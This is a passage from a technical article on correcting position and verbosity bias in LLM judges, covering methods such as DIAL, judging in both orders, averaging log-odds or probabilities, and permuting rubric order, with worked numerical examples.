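The loop calculation also relies on the judge's preferences being consistent with one another. If the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A for reasons unrelated to order, the calculation would count that cycle as a position effect. Showing a pair in both orders avoids this mistake.

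Ties complicate the estimate less than one might expect. *BayesJudge* extends the order-shift model by giving a tie its own weight, which stays the same in both orders. Suppose the judge in the example could also declare ties, with a weight halfway between those of two evenly matched answers' extremes:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share of decisive verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% | 80% |
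| A second | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 55% |

The last column matches the forced-choice example, so a researcher who drops the ties still gets the right gap and b under this model. That would not be true if the judge declared ties for some other reason connected with order. Cai and colleagues dropped 6.6% to 11.1% of the verdicts on each benchmark as ties. They acknowledge that tie rates can carry information about position, but they reached the same qualitative conclusions when they counted ties as half wins.

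### One shift for each judge

DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, gives every judge its own b. It combines the judges' corrected scores into a consensus, then adjusts that consensus to people's preferences using a limited number of human comparisons. They tested it on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM (a third set of answers with human preferences). Each judge made every comparison in both orders. The estimates of b differed between judges in size and direction, and they broadly tracked how often each judge changed its verdict after a swap.

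Cai and colleagues tested what happens when few pairs are swapped, using the five most order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2. For each pair of models, they kept every verdict in one fixed order but only 5% of the verdicts in the reverse order.

A Bradley–Terry model that ignored both answer order and differences between judges became markedly worse at predicting unseen human preferences. DIAL's predictions stayed stable on all three benchmarks, and also when Cai and colleagues added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, whatever it was. The fairest comparison is with a version of DIAL without b, because it uses the same human labels, and the artificial judges made that version worse.

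This is evidence that estimating b can improve agreement with people as well as consistency. However, the improvement comes from correcting an unbalanced dataset. An experimenter who can still choose the order could avoid most of the damage by tossing a coin to set it, without making extra calls, so DIAL is most useful for verdicts that someone else has already collected.

DIAL scores models rather than individual answers, so the gap between two models is the same on every question. In reality, which model gives the better answer can change from question to question. When a judge always gives its most probable verdict, much of the apparent randomness comes from these differences. The fitted b then describes how much position matters across the whole set of questions, and it may be wrong for any particular pair of answers.

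### Why averaged verdicts don't fit a Bradley–Terry model

Averaging a judge's win rates over both orders keeps the better candidate ahead, but Cai and colleagues prove that the averages generally no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model. That model requires gaps in log-odds to add up, so if A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 1, A must be ahead of C by 2.

If these are the true gaps and b is 2, the average win rates are 61% for A against B, 61% for B against C and 74% for A against C. A Bradley–Terry model that fits the first two rates exactly predicts only 71% for A against C. Averaging moves every win rate towards 50%, but it shrinks the log-odds proportionally more for close pairs than for lopsided ones, so no single set of scores fits all three rates.

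In practice this is a minor problem. The mismatch is 3 percentage points even with a large b of 2, and well below one point with a b of 0.59. Cai and colleagues note that for small shifts, averaging acts almost like a change of scale. Researchers who need only a ranking can usually ignore the mismatch, but those who report how much better one model is than another should average log-odds or fit b.

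### Asking in both orders

The oldest remedy for order effects in judges is to present the answers in both orders. According to Cai and colleagues, Peiyi Wang's group does this in balanced-position calibration and averages each answer's two scores. This doubles the number of calls but requires few assumptions about the cause. For example, if first place adds half a point, an answer worth 8 gets 8.5 and 8, and an answer worth 6 gets 6 and 6.5. The averages are 8.25 and 6.25, so the difference is still 2.

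In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suggested the stricter rule of declaring a tie unless the same answer wins in both orders. The rule's effect depends on how the researcher counts ties. If the judge in the example samples its two verdicts independently, A wins both times in 44% of cases, B wins both times in 9%, and the verdicts disagree in the other 47%. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 67.5%, the same as its average win rate across the two orders. Dropping the ties gives A 44 ÷ 53, or 83%.

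Position bias doesn't affect the 83%, because b cancels when we multiply the odds from the two orders. But the log-odds of 83% are twice the true gap, and halving them gives 69% again. A study that drops disagreements without halving the log-odds will therefore exaggerate the better model's lead.

Both versions of the rule discard how confident the judge was. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave the judge every pair in both orders. They compared taking its most probable verdict each time with using the probabilities it gave to all the possible verdicts. Using the probabilities was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, some of which involved scoring single answers instead of comparing pairs.

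The table shows their results when the judge picked the better of two MT-Bench answers. It covers only pairs that all the human annotators agreed on, and a tie earns half a point.

| Judge | Top verdicts, with explanation | Probabilities, with explanation | Top verdicts, no explanation | Probabilities, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 80.0% | 63.0% | 76.5% |
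| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 73.5% | 51.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 51.5% | 75.4% | 43.0% | 33.4% |

Mistral's 51.5% is close to what a judge would score if it always picked the answer in the same position, because every pair would then count as a tie after the swap. Yet its probabilities, averaged over both orders, identified the preferred answer 73.5% of the time. The order-shift model predicts this pattern for a judge whose shift is larger than most of the gaps between answers. Frequent ties in the judge's own replies could also explain the low score. In either case, the judge's probabilities contained information about which answer was better that its verdicts did not show.

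For GPT-4o, the gain was at most one point. The last row of the table shows that probabilities are not always safer. Prometheus 2 did much worse without an explanation, and using its probabilities lowered its accuracy further. Villuri and colleagues found with small judges that a probability read from the first token can also misrepresent the verdict the model would have given at the end of its reply.

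### Average the probabilities or the log-odds?

The order-shift model supports averaging log-odds, but this can be fragile when the probabilities are extreme. Suppose a judge gives A a 99.9% chance of winning when shown first and a 1% chance when shown second. Averaging the log-odds gives A a fair win rate of 76%. If the first number were 99% instead, the result would be exactly 50%. The same change barely moves the average of the probabilities, from 50.5% to 50%.

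Probabilities near 0 or 1 are common when the judge explains itself first, because the explanation usually settles the verdict. When GPT-4o ranked MT-Bench answers, Wang and colleagues found that the average standard deviation of its verdicts was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Few people would trust a model's distinction between 99% and 99.9% enough to let it decide the winner. For judges that explain first, plain averaging may therefore be the better choice even if the order-shift model is correct.

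### Second orders or new questions

Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls as judging it once. The same number of calls could instead be used to judge twice as many pairs once each, in random order. Both methods give an unbiased comparison of two models. Judging both orders is more precise only if a model's win rate, averaged over the two orders, has a standard deviation across questions of less than half the change in win rate caused by a swap.

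In the running example, a swap changes A's win rate by 25 points, so the limit is 12.5 points. If A's average win rate is 20% on half of the questions and 80% on the other half, the standard deviation is 30 points, and the calls are better used on new questions. But many benchmarks have a fixed set of questions. MT-Bench has only 80, and once a researcher has used them all, judging them again in the reverse order can still reduce the error.

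If the aim is to decide which of two particular answers is better, more questions don't help, and a single call to the judge leaves the whole order effect in the result.

### Is the shift constant?

Any method that estimates the shift b on some pairs and applies it to others assumes that b is the same for all of them. Cai and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating judges whose b varied from pair to pair. As the standard deviation of b rose from 0 to 1, the agreement between DIAL's ranking and the true human ranking fell from 0.978 to 0.932, where 1 means identical rankings. That was still higher than the 0.894 from the 800 human comparisons alone.

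These simulated variations were random, averaged zero for each judge and were unrelated to quality. Real variations may depend on quality. Yin and colleagues found that judges favoured the first of two good candidates and the second of two poor ones. If the shift is +0.5 for pairs of good answers and −0.5 for pairs of poor ones, a dataset with equal numbers of each will give an estimate close to zero, and the researcher may conclude that the judge has no order effect.

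Estimating b on good answers and applying it to poor ones is worse. With two equally poor answers, the fair rate is 50%, but the first would win 38% of the time before the correction, which is a log-odds of −0.5. Subtracting 0.5 lowers the log-odds to −1 and the win rate to 27%, doubling the error in log-odds.

The direction of a judge's order preference can also change between benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in one large swap experiment and the second on SummEval. Xu and colleagues estimated its b at −0.84, which also indicates a preference for the second answer. Correcting with a b estimated on one benchmark may therefore push verdicts the wrong way on another.

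Showing every pair in both orders and averaging one answer's log-odds of winning avoids this problem, because the average cancels whatever shift that pair has. The only requirement is that the shift is equally strong in both orders. If a good answer gains 1.0 in log-odds from coming first and a poor one gains only 0.2, the average overstates the good answer's lead by 0.4. The good answer still wins in this case, but it could lose if poor answers gained more from coming first than good ones.

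Cai and colleagues have verdicts that could test the assumption directly. The 20 models they compared on Chatbot Arena range from GPT-4 to much weaker ones such as Dolly, and the judges saw each comparison in both orders. A researcher could fit one b to pairs of strong models and another to pairs of weak ones. If the two values differed clearly, one b per judge would not be enough, and a correction would have to include the candidates' quality or use both orders every time.

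### What remains after correcting for order

A judge can favour no position and still disagree with people. Xu and colleagues tested this with sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements, so they knew which five were best. They wrote some answers tersely and padded the others with empty but authoritative-sounding phrases. Five of the cheaper judges strongly favoured the padded answers.

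On average, fitting these judges' verdicts without correction found 61% of the best answers, and so did combining the two orders by majority vote, the standard correction for position. Correcting for elaboration raised this to 85%. The result doesn't show that swapping is useless in general, because the uncorrected fit already used both orders of every pair, which left hardly any position bias for the vote to remove.

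Results from the strongest judges in the same experiment show that order may matter little once the data are balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated b of 1.42, so the first of two equal answers would win about 81% of the time. It still found all five of the best answers in each of the three sets it judged.

The model that Xu and colleagues use makes it clear why verdicts alone can't measure the taste for elaboration:

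log-odds that the first wins = quality gap + c × (difference in elaboration) + b

where c is the strength of the taste. An elaborate answer stays elaborate in every comparison. If we lower c by 0.5 and raise the quality of every elaborate answer by 0.5, all the predicted verdicts stay the same. Standard methods still return a value for c, but their built-in assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated determines it.

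That assumption can make a correction harmful. On SummEval, where people rated longer summaries higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%.

The remedy is to write each piece of content in both a terse and an elaborate version. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels, leaving only c and b. Xu and colleagues measured the evidence about c as the change in log-likelihood when they moved c by up to 1 from its best value. With ordinary comparisons, the change was 0.0000 nats at every dataset size. With paired versions, it rose from 10.8 nats for 8 pieces of content to 172.7 for 40. Even a change of 10.8 nats means that the verdicts are about 49,000 times more probable under the best value of c than under the worst value in that range.

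This controls for elaboration as a swap controls for position, but it takes more work. Forty pieces of content become 80 answers, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 6,320 calls. Someone also has to rewrite the answers without changing their quality, which is much harder than swapping two blocks of text.

### Changing the order of a rubric

When a judge scores one answer using a rubric, there are no candidates to swap, but a researcher can still rearrange the list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, by a different group (Xu and colleagues), compared three ways of using ten calls per text: ten orders that put each score in each place equally often, ten random orders, and the usual order repeated ten times. It averaged the scores from each method and compared them with human ratings.

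With balanced orders, judges agreed with people significantly better than with the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and significantly worse in none. The largest improvement in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS 20B on SummEval. Judges with a strong position bias benefited most. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two thirds of the gain and five gave 85%.

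Some of this gain may come from averaging scores rather than from removing bias. The judges normally ran at temperature zero, where ten calls with the same prompt give nearly the same score. Ten different prompts give different scores, and their average can capture finer distinctions than a single whole number. Either way, a researcher with a strongly biased judge can get most of the improvement from three to five calls in random orders, without a theory of why the bias exists.

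### Training a judge to be consistent

Training a judge takes work up front, but the trained judge then needs only one call per pair. Training also doesn't have to assume a constant b, since examples can teach a model to treat good and poor answers differently. Cai and colleagues cite two methods from 2026 that change the judge itself, FairJudge and one by Hongli Zhou and colleagues, and a 2025 method that uses a separate bias detector to correct the judge's verdicts.

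A judge can be consistent without being accurate, though. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes every swap test, and so does one that always declares a tie. PINE makes verdicts perfectly consistent without any training, but it made one judge clearly less accurate on reasoning pairs. A training method therefore has to reward correct verdicts as well as consistent ones.

If training raises a judge's consistency from 70% to 95%, the relevant comparison is between the trained judge asked once and the untrained judge asked in both orders, with its scores averaged. Both should be tested against human preferences held out of training. If the trained judge matched the untrained one, it would halve the number of calls. A better result would mean that training had also improved its assessment of quality, because averaging already removes a constant preference for either position.
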